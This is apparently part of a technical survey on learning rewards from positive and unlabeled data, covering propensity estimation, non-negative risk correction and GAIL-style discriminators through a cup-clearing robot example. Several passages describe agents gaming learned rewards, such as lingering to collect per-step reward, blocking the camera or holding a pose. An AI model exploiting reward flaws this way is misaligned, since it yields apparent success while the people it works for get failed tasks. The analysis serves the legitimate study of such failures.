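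The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features that affect marking, and a continuous feature does not divide outcomes into clear groups. The algorithms in both papers therefore fit the two functions together. They estimate how likely each unmarked outcome is to be good, refit both functions with those estimates, and repeat. Bekker and Davis warn that a propensity of 1 everywhere, as for the third owner in the first table, fits the data perfectly but is not the desired solution. Their algorithm lowers the estimated propensities a little in each round to favour solutions with local certainty, a preference that comes from the programmer and not from the marks.

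Bekker and colleagues tested the approach on eight datasets, to which they added artificial yes-or-no features that controlled the marking, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. Their method ranked outcomes significantly better than two methods that assume random labelling, and its propensity estimates were accurate on all but one dataset. Sometimes even the naive approach of calling every unmarked outcome bad beat the methods that assume random labelling. Those methods are designed to call the right number of outcomes good, so if they select outcomes from the wrong region, they call some bad outcomes good and some good outcomes bad. However, the researchers told the algorithm which features controlled the marking, whereas a real owner would have to work out which features influence her own marking.

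If the classes do not overlap, the designer does not need such a list. A single mark then shows that outcomes of that kind are always good, so the propensity for that kind equals its labelling rate. This gives 0.4 for the cupboard and 0.2 for the dishwasher, as for the first owner. The same assumption contradicted the cup log under random labelling but no longer does, although one mistaken mark would now be enough to make hiding cups under a cloth count as a success. Gerych and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, give two alternative sets of assumptions, each of which determines the propensity uniquely. One restricts the distribution of the data and leaves the form of the propensity open, while the other fixes that form and assumes less about the data.

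### When both factors have a known form

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, take the idea of a fixed form furthest. They assume that both factors are logistic functions of the features. The logistic function,

σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)),

turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. In their double logistic model,

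y(x) = σ(β₀ + β · x) and e(x) = σ(γ₀ + γ · x),

where x is a list of p numerical features, β and γ are lists of p coefficients, and β₀ and γ₀ are constants. Unlike the probabilistic gap, this allows the propensity to fall as the success probability rises.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the product s(x) = e(x) · y(x) when both factors have this form. Suppose some coefficients (b₀, b) and (g₀, g) also satisfy

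s(x) = σ(b₀ + b · x) · σ(g₀ + g · x)

for every x in ℝᵖ, that is, for every list of p real numbers. Then either (b₀, b) = (β₀, β) and (g₀, g) = (γ₀, γ), or (b₀, b) = (γ₀, γ) and (g₀, g) = (β₀, β). In other words, the labelling rate determines the two functions uniquely, except that they may have changed places. The theorem assumes nothing about how the features are distributed, and Furmańczyk and colleagues extend it to some other S-shaped curves.

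A short calculation shows why this works. Write u for β₀ + β · x and v for γ₀ + γ · x. Then

1/s(x) = (1 + exp(−u)) · (1 + exp(−v)) = 1 + exp(−u) + exp(−v) + exp(−u − v).

Such a curve splits into exponentials in only one way, so it determines u and v. But swapping u and v leaves the sum unchanged, so the curve does not determine which one belongs to the goal.

The theorem does not apply to three named places, so suppose a camera gives each kitchen two scores, one for the condition of the cups and one for how visible they are from the kitchen door. Fitting the model to the marks produces two factors, σ(3 · condition) and σ(visibility). These could mean that the owner wants the cups to be intact and tends to mark kitchens where she can see them, or that she wants the cups to be visible and tends to mark kitchens where they are intact.

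| Kitchen | Labelling rate | y(x) if she wants intact cups | y(x) if she wants visible cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact cups, out of sight (condition 1, visibility −1) | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Chipped cups, in full view (condition −1, visibility 1) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

Both readings predict every labelling rate exactly, but they rank the two kitchens in opposite orders. The marks determine two factors, the goal and a marking habit, but not which is which.

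The same symmetry appears in the quantity that the fitting procedure maximises. Let S be 1 for a marked outcome and 0 for an unmarked one. The expected log-likelihood, which measures how well a pair of coefficient lists predicts the marks, is the average of

S · log s(x) + (1 − S) · log(1 − s(x)).

The coefficients enter only through the product s(x), and swapping β and γ only changes the order of its factors. So if Q(β, γ) is this average, with the constants included in β and γ, then Q(β, γ) = Q(γ, β). If Q has a peak at (β, γ), it has an equally high peak at (γ, β), and more data cannot make one higher than the other.

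Furmańczyk and colleagues break the tie by assuming that the goal's coefficients have a larger norm than the propensity's, where the norm is the sum of the absolute values, including the constant. Under this condition the true pair is the only maximum. Rejchel and colleagues make the same assumption and swap the two estimates if the propensity's has the larger norm. The data therefore cannot contradict the condition, since the procedure would relabel any result that seemed to violate it.

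In the kitchen example the norms are 3 and 1, so the rule selects intact cups as the owner's goal. If an engineer had recorded visibility in units ten times as large, its coefficient would be 10 instead of 1, and the rule would select visible cups. The proof works for any norm, as both papers note, but different norms can give different answers. Counting the constant in the norm causes another problem, because an owner who marks only about one good kitchen in a thousand has a γ₀ of around −7, which is enough here to give the propensity the larger norm. The rule could then wrongly select her marking habit as her goal.

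A designer might be able to justify the condition if she had put all the features on a common scale and had reason to think that her judgement of what is good depends strongly on them while her marking is nearly random. Few people know this about themselves with any precision. A simpler fact would be more useful, such as that she does not care whether she can see the cups from the door. That identifies visibility as part of the marking habit without any comparison of norms.

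The reported experiments give little evidence of how often the swap happens. Furmańczyk and colleagues compared several methods on two artificial and eight real datasets. One of their own two methods, which alternates between estimating the two factors, had the lowest approximation error on eight of the ten datasets under random labelling, and again under one of two feature-dependent schemes. It also did about as well on artificial data that did not follow the logistic form. But when they made the marking of the artificial data depend on the features, the propensity rose in the same direction as the success probability, so a learner that confused the two would still have ranked the outcomes correctly. The kitchen example is a harder test because its two factors change in different directions.

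### Two marking habits and the goals they produce

Many owners mark only the successes they happen to see. In *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data*, Kato, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe this as a two-stage process in which a person must encounter an outcome before labelling it. The same applies when the marks are clicks or copied answers. The propensity is then the chance that the owner sees a good outcome times the chance that she marks it after seeing it.

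Suppose cups in the cupboard are always fine, and the owner looks there after 40 per cent of runs. Cups on an open shelf are fine 70 per cent of the time, because the cat knocks some down, but she notices the shelf after 90 per cent of runs. If she marks every success she sees, the labelling rate is 0.4 for the cupboard and 0.63 for the shelf. A learner that assumes random labelling infers that she prefers the shelf, so the robot learns to put cups where she will notice them. Using the probabilistic gap leads to the same mistake, because it also ranks outcomes by how often they are marked. If the owner knew how often she looked in each place, she could divide each labelling rate by that frequency to recover the success rate.

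Other owners mostly mark successes that impress them. One such owner expects the robot to put the cups away one at a time, so she marks only 5 per cent of those successes. She is more impressed when it carries all eight cups in one trip, and she marks 80 per cent of those successes. Bekker and colleagues describe a similar bias in databases that software compiles from the web, where there is more text about top professional sports teams than about lower-level ones, even though facts about the lower-level teams are just as true.

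Suppose the owner is happy with the kitchen 95 per cent of the time when the robot uses the careful method and 60 per cent of the time when it makes a single trip. The labelling rates are then 0.0475 and 0.48, so the single trip appears to be about ten times as good. The robot will carry all eight cups at once every evening, and the owner will be unhappy with the result on four evenings out of ten.

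## Estimating success and using the estimate as a reward

A designer who can rule out such marking habits and has a value for the class prior, α, still has to train a network to estimate how likely an outcome is to be good, then turn that estimate into a reward.

The owner in the earlier example has 140 photographs of good kitchens (80 cupboard, 60 dishwasher) and a separate log of 1,000 final states (200 cupboard, 300 dishwasher, 500 cloth). Suppose she likes every cupboard state, half of the dishwasher states and none of the cloth states, so α is 0.35.

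### Measuring errors without labelled failures

A classifier gives each outcome a score and accepts the outcome if the score is high enough. A loss function sets the penalty for each score, depending on whether the outcome is actually good or bad. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The risk is the average loss over all outcomes, so with the 0–1 loss it is the share of outcomes that the classifier gets wrong.

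The calculation needs four averages:

| Symbol | Outcomes in the average | Verdict treated as correct |
|---|---|---|
| P⁺ | Good outcomes | Good |
| P⁻ | Good outcomes | Bad |
| N⁻ | Bad outcomes | Bad |
| U⁻ | The whole unlabelled pool | Bad |

The risk is

R = α · P⁺ + (1 − α) · N⁻.

The photographs are enough to estimate P⁺, but N⁻ seems to require a sample of failures. However, the pool is a mixture of good and bad outcomes, so

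U⁻ = α · P⁻ + (1 − α) · N⁻.

Solving this for the missing term gives (1 − α) · N⁻ = U⁻ − α · P⁻, and therefore

R = α · P⁺ + U⁻ − α · P⁻.

The designer first treats everything in the pool as a failure. This wrongly penalises the classifier for accepting the good outcomes in the pool, but she can estimate the average penalty from the photographs and subtract it.

For example, a rule that accepts only cupboard states rejects 60 of the 140 photographs, so P⁺ is 3/7 and P⁻ is 4/7. It accepts 200 of the robot's 1,000 states, so U⁻ is 0.2. The estimated risk is 0.15 + 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.15. This is correct because the rule's only mistake is to reject 150 good dishwasher states.

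The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true risk for any classifier fixed in advance. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014) introduced the first version in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*. It works for losses whose two penalties always add up to 1, such as the 0–1 loss. For these losses, P⁻ = 1 − P⁺, so the formula becomes 2α · P⁺ + U⁻ − α. A designer can minimise this with ordinary software that separates the photographs from the pool, if it lets her weight the two kinds of error differently.

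The choice of loss matters more here than in ordinary classification. The hinge loss, a standard choice, does not satisfy the condition and adds a penalty that grows with α. In a test on handwritten zeros and sevens with a pool that was 90 per cent positive, the hinge loss led the classifier to label everything positive, with an error rate of 9.92 per cent. A loss that satisfied the condition gave 1.78 per cent. But with losses of that kind, the search for the best classifier can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) avoids this by using different losses for the positive and unlabelled samples, and reports the same accuracy with much less computation.

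The formula also assumes that the pool is intact. In a single marked log, the unmarked pile has lost some of its good states, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, show that the standard estimator is then biased. If the owner removes her 140 marked states from the log, the cupboard-only rule accepts 120 of the remaining 860, and the estimate drops from 0.15 to about 0.09. For a rule that accepts the dishwasher too, it drops from 0.15 to about 0.07. The two rules make equally many mistakes, but the biased estimate favours the more lenient one. With U⁻ now measured on the unmarked pile alone, the corrected formula is

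R = α · P⁺ − (1 − c) · α · P⁻ + (1 − cα) · U⁻.

Putting the marked states back into the pool has the same effect. Without such an adjustment, methods designed for two samples did significantly worse on single logs in their benchmark. No method was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did well.

### When a network memorises the photographs

An estimate that is unbiased for a fixed classifier can be badly wrong for the classifier that training selects, because training looks for whatever makes the estimate low. Suppose a large network memorises the 140 photographs, accepts those exact images and rejects every image in the robot's log. Then P⁺ is 0, P⁻ is 1 and U⁻ is 0, so with the 0–1 loss

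R = 0 + 0 − 0.35 = −0.35.

True risk cannot be negative, because a classifier cannot make fewer than zero mistakes. This network's true risk on new kitchens is +0.35, because it rejects everything there. The subtraction was meant to cancel the penalty for accepting good states in the pool, but the network incurs no such penalty because it accepts none of them. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can fall indefinitely, because P⁻ keeps growing as the network becomes more confident about the photographs.

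In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled images. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero. On new digits, the network at first did better than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, but ended up doing worse.

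Their remedy uses the fact that U⁻ − α · P⁻ stands in for (1 − α) · N⁻, an average loss on failures, which cannot be negative. So they replace it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

R̃ = α · P⁺ + max{0, U⁻ − α · P⁻}.

Training proceeds in small batches of photographs and pool images:

1. Compute r = U⁻ − α · P⁻ for the batch.
2. If r is at least −β, where β is a small tolerance, adjust the network to lower the whole estimated risk.
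3. If r is below −β, adjust the network in the direction that raises r, possibly with a smaller step. This makes it less confident about the photographs and less ready to reject the pool.
4. Move on to the next batch.

Step 3 matters because the formula alone does not identify the memorising network as a bad classifier. The network's corrected risk is exactly 0, which is still the best possible value. But pushing the estimate below zero no longer lowers the corrected risk, and step 3 reverses the movement towards memorisation. Taking the absolute value of r instead of cutting it off at zero would give the memorising network a risk of 0.35. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) considers truncating at zero ad hoc and proposes a replacement meant to tolerate moderate errors in α.

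The corrected estimator is slightly biased upwards, because the correction can only raise the estimate. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, for a fixed classifier whose average loss on failures stays above some positive number. They also trained deep networks on four datasets of images, text and numerical features, each time with 1,000 positive examples. The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four, and the correction fixed this. On three datasets, the corrected method also beat an ordinary classifier trained on the same positive examples and, by their formula, about 250 to 560 labelled negatives. The two performed about equally on the fourth.

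### Setting α too high or too low

The designer has to enter some value for α, and the marks may not determine the right one. Call her value a. For each kind of outcome, the formula then estimates the good share of the pool as a · f₊(x) and the bad share as f(x) − a · f₊(x), and the classifier with the lowest risk accepts x if the first is larger. Since α · f₊(x) = y(x) · f(x), it accepts x if

y(x) > α/(2a).

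With the correct α, the cut-off is 0.5, as it should be. If the true α is 0.175, because half of the apparent successes are failures for a reason the log doesn't record, but the designer enters 0.35, the cut-off is 0.25. The classifier then accepts even outcomes that fail almost three times in four. If the true α is 0.35 and she enters 0.175 or less, the cut-off is at least 1 and the classifier accepts nothing. Du Plessis and colleagues derive the same limit and conclude that the method fails if the designer's value is at most half the true one.

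Errors in α matter less when most of the pool is good. If 90 per cent of the pool is good and the designer enters 85 per cent, the cut-off moves only to 0.53. If 10 per cent is good and she enters 5 per cent, it moves to 1. An untrained robot rarely succeeds, so the estimate of α has to be most accurate at the start of training.

Kiryo and colleagues tested their corrected method with values of α from 20 per cent too low to 20 per cent too high. On the handwritten digits, larger errors did more harm, and underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On the other three datasets, a value 10 per cent too high worked as well as the true one or better. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a higher value triggers the non-negative correction more often and so protects the network from overfitting. This benefit is a side effect of training with limited data, so it isn't evidence that more of the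 pool was good.

Xu and Denil saw the same two problems when they trained a simulated robot arm to lift an object. A low value made the classifier label nearly every trajectory a failure, and a high value made it label nearly every trajectory a success. They tried several values and chose 0.5 because it produced the best policy, but this method requires some other way to measure how good a policy is.

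Designers cannot tune α by minimizing the estimated risk because, as *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* points out, setting α to 1 and accepting everything gives a risk of zero, even on held-out data. But a small error in α has a limited effect on the risk. For a multi-class version with a bounded loss, *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* proves that the additional risk grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the class priors.

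### How many examples are enough

The 2025 paper *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* gives finite-sample bounds, all of which are for two independently drawn samples. The bounds depend on the error ε the designer will tolerate, the probability δ that the learner exceeds that error, and the VC dimension d. The VC dimension measures how flexible the available rules are. It is the largest number of outcomes that the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

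In the easiest case, the designer marks at random and some available rule makes no mistakes. The learner does not need α. It considers the rules that accept every marked example and picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled examples. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples of each kind, so halving the error takes about twice as much data. For marked examples, no method can do substantially better. The lower bound for unlabelled examples uses a different measure of flexibility, which never exceeds d.

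If marking depends on the features, but some rule still makes no mistakes, the number of marked examples needed rises by a factor of about 1/r, where r is smaller the more the marks neglect some part of the good outcomes. For example, suppose an owner likes every cupboard state and every dishwasher state. The dishwasher holds 3/5 of her good states but appears in only 3/7 of her photographs, so r is (3/7)/(3/5) = 5/7 and she needs about 1.4 times as many photographs. The bound becomes infinite if she never photographs a kind of kitchen that she likes.

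In the cup example, every rule makes mistakes because the log does not show which half of the dishwasher states is good. If α is known and labelling is random, the learner can get its error within ε of the best available rule's. The positive and unlabelled samples must both grow in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as much data.

If α is unknown, even unlimited data may not be enough to find the best rule. Suppose the robot always uses the dishwasher and the owner likes either 35 or 65 per cent of the results. In both cases the photographs and the log contain only dishwashers. Accepting them gives an error rate of 65 per cent in the first case, and rejecting them gives the same rate in the second. The best rule in each case has an error rate of 35 per cent. In general, a learner that doesn't know α cannot guarantee an error rate lower than max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α) times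 that of the best rule, or about 1.86 times when α is 0.35.

A rough value of α helps. Apart from sampling error, the bound limits the error to 1.4 times the best error if the designer's value is 20 per cent too high, and to 1.67 times if it is 20 per cent too low. These are worst-case limits, but underestimating α also did more harm than overestimating it in Kiryo and colleagues' results on handwritten digits.

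Other bounds compare this kind of data with ordinary labelled data. According to the condition that Kiryo and colleagues take from Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, positive and unlabelled data have the tighter error bound if

α/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − α)/√n₋,

where n₊, nᵤ and n₋ are the numbers of positive, unlabelled and negative examples. With 140 photographs, 1,000 robot runs and α at 0.35, they beat the alternative of labelling failures unless the owner can label more than about 110 of them. With unlimited runs, the figure rises to about 480. The condition compares guarantees, though, and the actual errors may be ordered differently.

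None of these bounds is very informative for a network that can memorise its training data. If the available rules can classify all the examples in every possible way, d is at least the sample size, and the bounds require more data than the designer has.

### Rewarding the final outcome

A reward has to do less than a classifier because it only needs to rank the robot's policies correctly, and the designer can often achieve this without knowing α. Wang, Wu and colleagues use a related fact to choose between trained classifiers without labelled failures. They count how often a classifier scores a marked example above an unlabelled one. Some of the unlabelled examples are good, which lowers the count, but under random labelling the classifier with the higher expected count is also better at separating good outcomes from bad ones. They can compute this measure without α, but they need α for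 their substitute for accuracy.

A correct ranking of outcomes is not enough to rank policies, however, because a policy produces different outcomes on different runs. Suppose the owner marks a single log at random, and the robot gets a reward of s(x) once, at the end of each run. Since s(x) = c · y(x), the average reward of a policy is

E[s(x)] = c · E[y(x)],

and E[y(x)] is the share of its runs that succeed. Multiplying every policy's success rate by the same c changes no comparison between policies. A robot that always uses the dishwasher earns 0.2 per run. One that reaches the cupboard 60 per cent of the time and otherwise hides the cups under the cloth earns 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The second succeeds 1.2 times as often as the first, whether c is 0.4, 0.8 or 1.

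This works only if y(x) is the same for every policy. If the features record only where the cups end up, a policy that throws cups into the cupboard gets the same 0.4 as one that sets them down gently.

The designer can multiply the reward by any positive number and add any constant without changing how it ranks policies, but other changes can alter the ranking. An outcome that succeeds half the time has the same success rate as a fair coin toss between an outcome that always succeeds and one that never does, so a reward that ranks policies by success must give both the same average. The same argument applies to a coin with any bias. If outcomes with every success probability are possible, the reward must be a straight-line function of y(x). An increasing but curved function would rank single outcomes correctly but could still rank policies incorrectly.

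### Scores from two separate samples

With separate photographs, designers commonly train a discriminator, D(x), to tell the photographs from the robot's own states. If both samples are the same size, or the training program draws equally from both, a well-trained discriminator approaches

D(x) = f₊(x)/(f₊(x) + f(x)) = y(x)/(y(x) + α).

The odds are therefore

D(x)/(1 − D(x)) = y(x)/α.

They are proportional to the success probability, so as a reward at the end of each run they rank policies correctly, even if the designer does not know α. But many systems use a different function of D. Xu and Denil, for example, use −log(1 − D), a reward they take over from adversarial imitation, in which the agent learns to produce behaviour that a discriminator cannot tell from an expert's. For the discriminator above,

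−log(1 − D(x)) = log(1 + y(x)/α),

which rises more and more slowly as y(x) increases. Suppose the robot can either use the dishwasher, where it succeeds half the time, or try to reach the cupboard. Half of its attempts end in the cupboard, where y is 1. The others end on a cluttered shelf, where y is 0.1. Trying for the cupboard succeeds 55 per cent of the time. With α at 0.35 and natural logarithms, the average rewards are:

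| Reward | Dishwasher (succeeds 50% of the time) | Trying for the cupboard (55%) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/(1 − D) | 1.429 | 1.571 | Cupboard attempt |
| D | 0.588 | 0.481 | Dishwasher |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.887 | 0.801 | Dishwasher |
| log D | −0.531 | −0.902 | Dishwasher |
| log(D/(1 − D)) | 0.357 | −0.101 | Dishwasher |

All five functions rank the three individual outcomes correctly, but only the odds function favours the policy that succeeds more often. The other four make the robot too cautious because they subtract more for a bad outcome than they add for an equally large improvement.

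The size of this error depends on the ratio of photographs to states in the training data. If the discriminator trains on all 140 photographs and all 1,000 states, the odds become 0.14 · y(x)/α, and −log(1 − D) is 0.182 for the dishwasher and 0.188 for the cupboard attempt. The order is now correct because −log(1 − D) is nearly linear in the odds when they are small. Changing the sampling ratio can therefore change which policy the robot learns, even though the ratio has nothing to do with the owner's wishes.

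In other set-ups, −log(1 − D) encourages the robot to take excessive risks. If the discriminator learns from the unbiased or non-negative risk estimator with the logistic loss, D approaches y(x) itself, provided that α is correct. The reward −log(1 − y) then rises ever more steeply, and without limit, as y approaches 1. A policy whose outcomes always have a success probability of 0.9 earns 2.30, while one that alternates between 0.99 and 0.5 earns an average of 2.65, although it succeeds only about 75 per cent of the time. Xu and Denil's method combines this reward with the non-negative estimator, so it could have this problem wherever an outcome can be almost certain to succeed.

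The right reward depends on how the designer trained D:

| How D learns | What D approaches | Reward proportional to y(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked against unmarked states in one log | c · y(x) | D |
| Photographs against a separate pool, in equal numbers | y(x)/(y(x) + α) | D/(1 − D) |
| Unbiased or non-negative estimator, with a for α | (a/α) · y(x) | D |

The table assumes random labelling, plenty of data and a loss that makes D estimate a probability, such as the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss that Kiryo and colleagues used in their experiments instead pushes D towards 0 or 1, depending on which side of the cut-off the outcome lies. An outcome that succeeds 60 per cent of the time therefore gets almost the same score as one that always succeeds.

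The last row also shows that a wrong value of α doesn't necessarily harm the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every score by the same number. This uniform scaling fails when the value entered is above the ceiling on α. If the designer enters 0.5 in the cup example, scaling would give the cupboard a score of 0.5/0.35, or about 1.43. D cannot exceed 1, so the cupboard loses part of its lead over the dishwasher.

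### When the designer needs c or α after all

A designer may prefer a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the obvious place to divide the scores is D = 0.5. For a discriminator that compares photographs with a pool in equal numbers, D exceeds 0.5 exactly when

y(x) > α.

It therefore accepts everything that is more likely to succeed than an average outcome in the pool. With α at 0.35, it accepts an outcome that fails 60 per cent of the time. It accepts nearly anything that succeeds occasionally if the robot almost never succeeds. To accept only outcomes that are more likely to succeed than fail, the designer would have to know α and set the threshold at D = 0.5/(0.5 + α), which is about 0.59 when α is 0.35.

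Xu and Denil use a threshold of 0.5 differently in one system, where a separate network predicts the reward. The discriminator D estimates whether a state resembles those the network was trained on, and the agent gets the predicted reward where D is above 0.5 and no reward elsewhere. Because D is trained with the non-negative estimator, the threshold corresponds to a probability of 1/2 if they have set α correctly and α/(2a) if they have not.

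The level of y(x) also matters when the robot has to weigh success against a cost. Suppose a success is worth 10 cents to the owner, and carrying the cups to the cupboard uses 3 cents more electricity than carrying them to the dishwasher. The labelling rate in her marked log is 0.2 higher for the cupboard, so the success probability is 0.2/c higher. This adds 5 cents of expected value if c is 0.4, which justifies the extra electricity, but only 2.5 cents if c is 0.8, which does not. The log is the same in both cases, so the designer cannot subtract the cost of electricity from the score without knowing the score's scale.

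Some mistakes can also be worse than others. If accepting a broken cup is three times as bad as rejecting an intact one, the classifier should accept an outcome only when y(x) is above 0.75, and converting that threshold to one on s(x) again requires c. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (2018) derives the risk when the two errors are weighted differently. Its proof that the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best applies only when false acceptances are no worse than false rejections, so a designer who considers false acceptances worse cannot rely on it.

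Finally, the scale of the reward changes when the pool changes. Suppose the robot learns to stop hiding cups under the cloth but still uses the cupboard and the dishwasher in the ratio of 2 to 3. The pool is now 40 per cent cupboard and 60 per cent dishwasher, and α rises from 0.35 to 0.7. The odds for a cupboard state fall from 2.86 to 1.43, which were the odds for a dishwasher state before. If the robot compares a dishwasher reward stored from its early runs with a recent cupboard reward, it will treat an outcome that succeeds half the time as equal to one that always succeeds. The designer can avoid this by scoring old and new states with the same discriminator or, if she knows α at each stage, by multiplying the odds by α. Xu and Denil acknowledge that α should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed.

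### Rewarding every time step

The results on ranking policies assume one reward per run. Many systems, including Xu and Denil's, instead reward the agent at every time step because frequent feedback makes learning easier. The total reward then depends on how long the agent spends in each state as well as on which state it ends in.

Suppose a run ends as soon as the cups are in the cupboard, and the robot receives a reward of −log(1 − D) at every step, with α at 0.35. Finishing gives a reward of 1.35. Holding the cups in front of the open cupboard, a state the owner would accept one time in ten, gives 0.25 per step. Six steps of holding the cups therefore give 1.51, more than finishing. The robot can also collect both rewards, so its best plan is to stand there until the run is about to time out and then put the cups away.

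Switching to a negative reward creates the opposite problem. Log D is always below zero, so every additional step lowers the robot's total reward. If dropping a cup ends the run, the robot may get a higher total by dropping it at once than by carrying it carefully to the cupboard. Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference when there is one reward per run, but when there is a reward at every step, it can make a robot that used to linger end the run early instead.

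Knowing y(x) exactly would not solve this. Suppose every run lasts 100 steps and the robot receives a reward of y(x) at each step after it has put the cups away. The dishwasher takes 10 steps to reach and then gives a reward of 0.5 at each of the remaining 90 steps, for a total of 45. The cupboard takes 60 steps to reach and then gives a reward of 1 at each of the remaining 40 steps, for a total of 40. So the robot chooses the dishwasher and succeeds half as often as it could. An owner who needs the table cleared quickly might accept that, but her photographs don't show how much she values speed.

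A designer who wants feedback at every step can reward the change in a score proportional to y(x), instead of the score itself. Moving towards the cupboard then gives a positive reward, moving away gives an equal negative reward, and standing still gives none. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total reward over a run is the final score minus the starting score, however long the robot takes.

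## When the agent produces its own unlabelled data

A robot that learns by practising adds to the unlabelled pool with every run. At first almost all of these runs are failures, but more of them succeed as the robot improves. The best-known method of this kind trains its discriminator to treat every run in the pool as a failure, including the successful ones.

### Telling the agent from the expert

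Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted to train a policy from recordings of an expert, with no reward signal and no chance to ask the expert for more. Their method, known as GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. The discriminator takes a training step towards telling the agent's records from the expert's.
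3. The policy takes a training step towards behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's.

The idea comes from image generation, where one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Ho and Ermon show that this training brings the agent's distribution of situations and actions closer to the expert's. If the two distributions match exactly, the discriminator can do no better than chance. In simulated locomotion tasks, the agent almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, and a simulated humanoid equalled its expert with every amount of data they tried.

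A robot can match the expert data and still fail some of the time. Suppose the cup owner's photographs are the expert data, with 4/7 showing the cupboard and 3/7 the dishwasher, and the discriminator's only input is where the cups are. As before, she likes every cupboard state and half of the dishwasher states. A robot that always uses the cupboard therefore succeeds every time. Yet D is only 0.36 for the cupboard, because the robot uses it more often than it appears in the photographs, and close to 1 for the dishwasher. The reward therefore favours the dishwasher until the robot uses each place as often as it appears in the photographs, at which point the robot succeeds 79 per cent of the time. D is then 0.5 for both places, so the final discriminator contains no information about which is better.

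A second problem arises even if the agent's successes match the expert's in every feature that matters for the task. Suppose the discriminator uses only those features and sees equal numbers of expert and agent examples. It classifies the expert's examples and the agent's failures correctly, but it classifies the agent's successes as the expert's. If the agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the discriminator is right in 97.5 per cent of cases. If the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it is right in only 55 per cent. It can do better only by using an irrelevant difference, such as the lighting in the expert's recordings. The possible gain from such a difference grows from 2.5 percentage points to 45 as the agent improves. Once the discriminator uses one, it gives the agent's successes and failures the same low score, so the policy can no longer learn from the scores which behaviour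 succeeds.

### Discriminators that memorise the demonstrations

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observed this with a simulated robot arm. They recorded 100 human demonstrations of lifting a red block and trained a version of GAIL on them. Its best score in the first 12 hours of training was about 165 out of 200. When they added two irrelevant blocks, its best score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration, so it could recognise an expert recording regardless of what the arm did.

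Two further tests support this explanation. In one, Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training runs from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the agent's runs from the human's. The agent did much better. In the other, they recorded 25 new demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator soon classified these as the agent's, although they showed a human doing the task correctly.

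A smaller or more heavily regularised network doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to determine whether the arm has lifted the right one. The researchers' remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each run, before either the expert or the agent has done anything useful. A discriminator that can distinguish the expert's frames from the agent's at this stage must be using irrelevant features, so TRAIL trains it to do worse on them. With the two extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180, but only about 10 without randomly altered training images.

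TRAIL also cuts the agent's runs short when the discriminator's score stays high for ten steps. This keeps successes rare in the agent's data, which in effect holds the class prior, α, near zero, so treating all of that data as failures is almost correct.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) treats the same problem as one of spurious correlations and warns that the policy may converge on situations that do not correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

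### Reward models that are too generous

A reward model trained on human ratings tends to fail in the opposite direction, by giving the policy too much reward. Its predictions may be far too high or far too low for states unlike any that people have rated. Predictions that are too low do little harm if the policy never visits those states, but training leads the policy towards states where the predictions are too high.

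Xu and Denil give three examples from simulation:

- A walking figure earned a high predicted reward by holding a walking pose without moving.
- An arm that was supposed to lift a toy banana dropped it and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high.
- An arm that was supposed to stack blocks blocked the camera so that none of them were visible.

In each case the policy had found images unlike those in the rated data. The same thing can happen with a classifier trained on examples of success. Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward.

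### One correction for both problems

Xu and Denil address both problems by treating the agent's states as unlabelled. For imitation, the positive examples are the expert's states, and the discriminator minimises a version of the non-negative risk from the previous section:

R̃ = η · P⁺ + max{−β, U⁻ − η · P⁻}.

Here η is the value the designer enters for α, β is the same small tolerance as before, P⁺ and P⁻ are averages over the expert's states, and U⁻ is an average over the agent's states. The agent still receives GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), but D is now supposed to separate successes from failures instead of the expert from the agent.

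The program takes its positive examples from whole demonstrations, including frames where the arm has not touched anything yet. A high D therefore means that a state looks like part of a successful run, not that the task is complete. The opening frame of a failed run can look exactly like that of a successful one.

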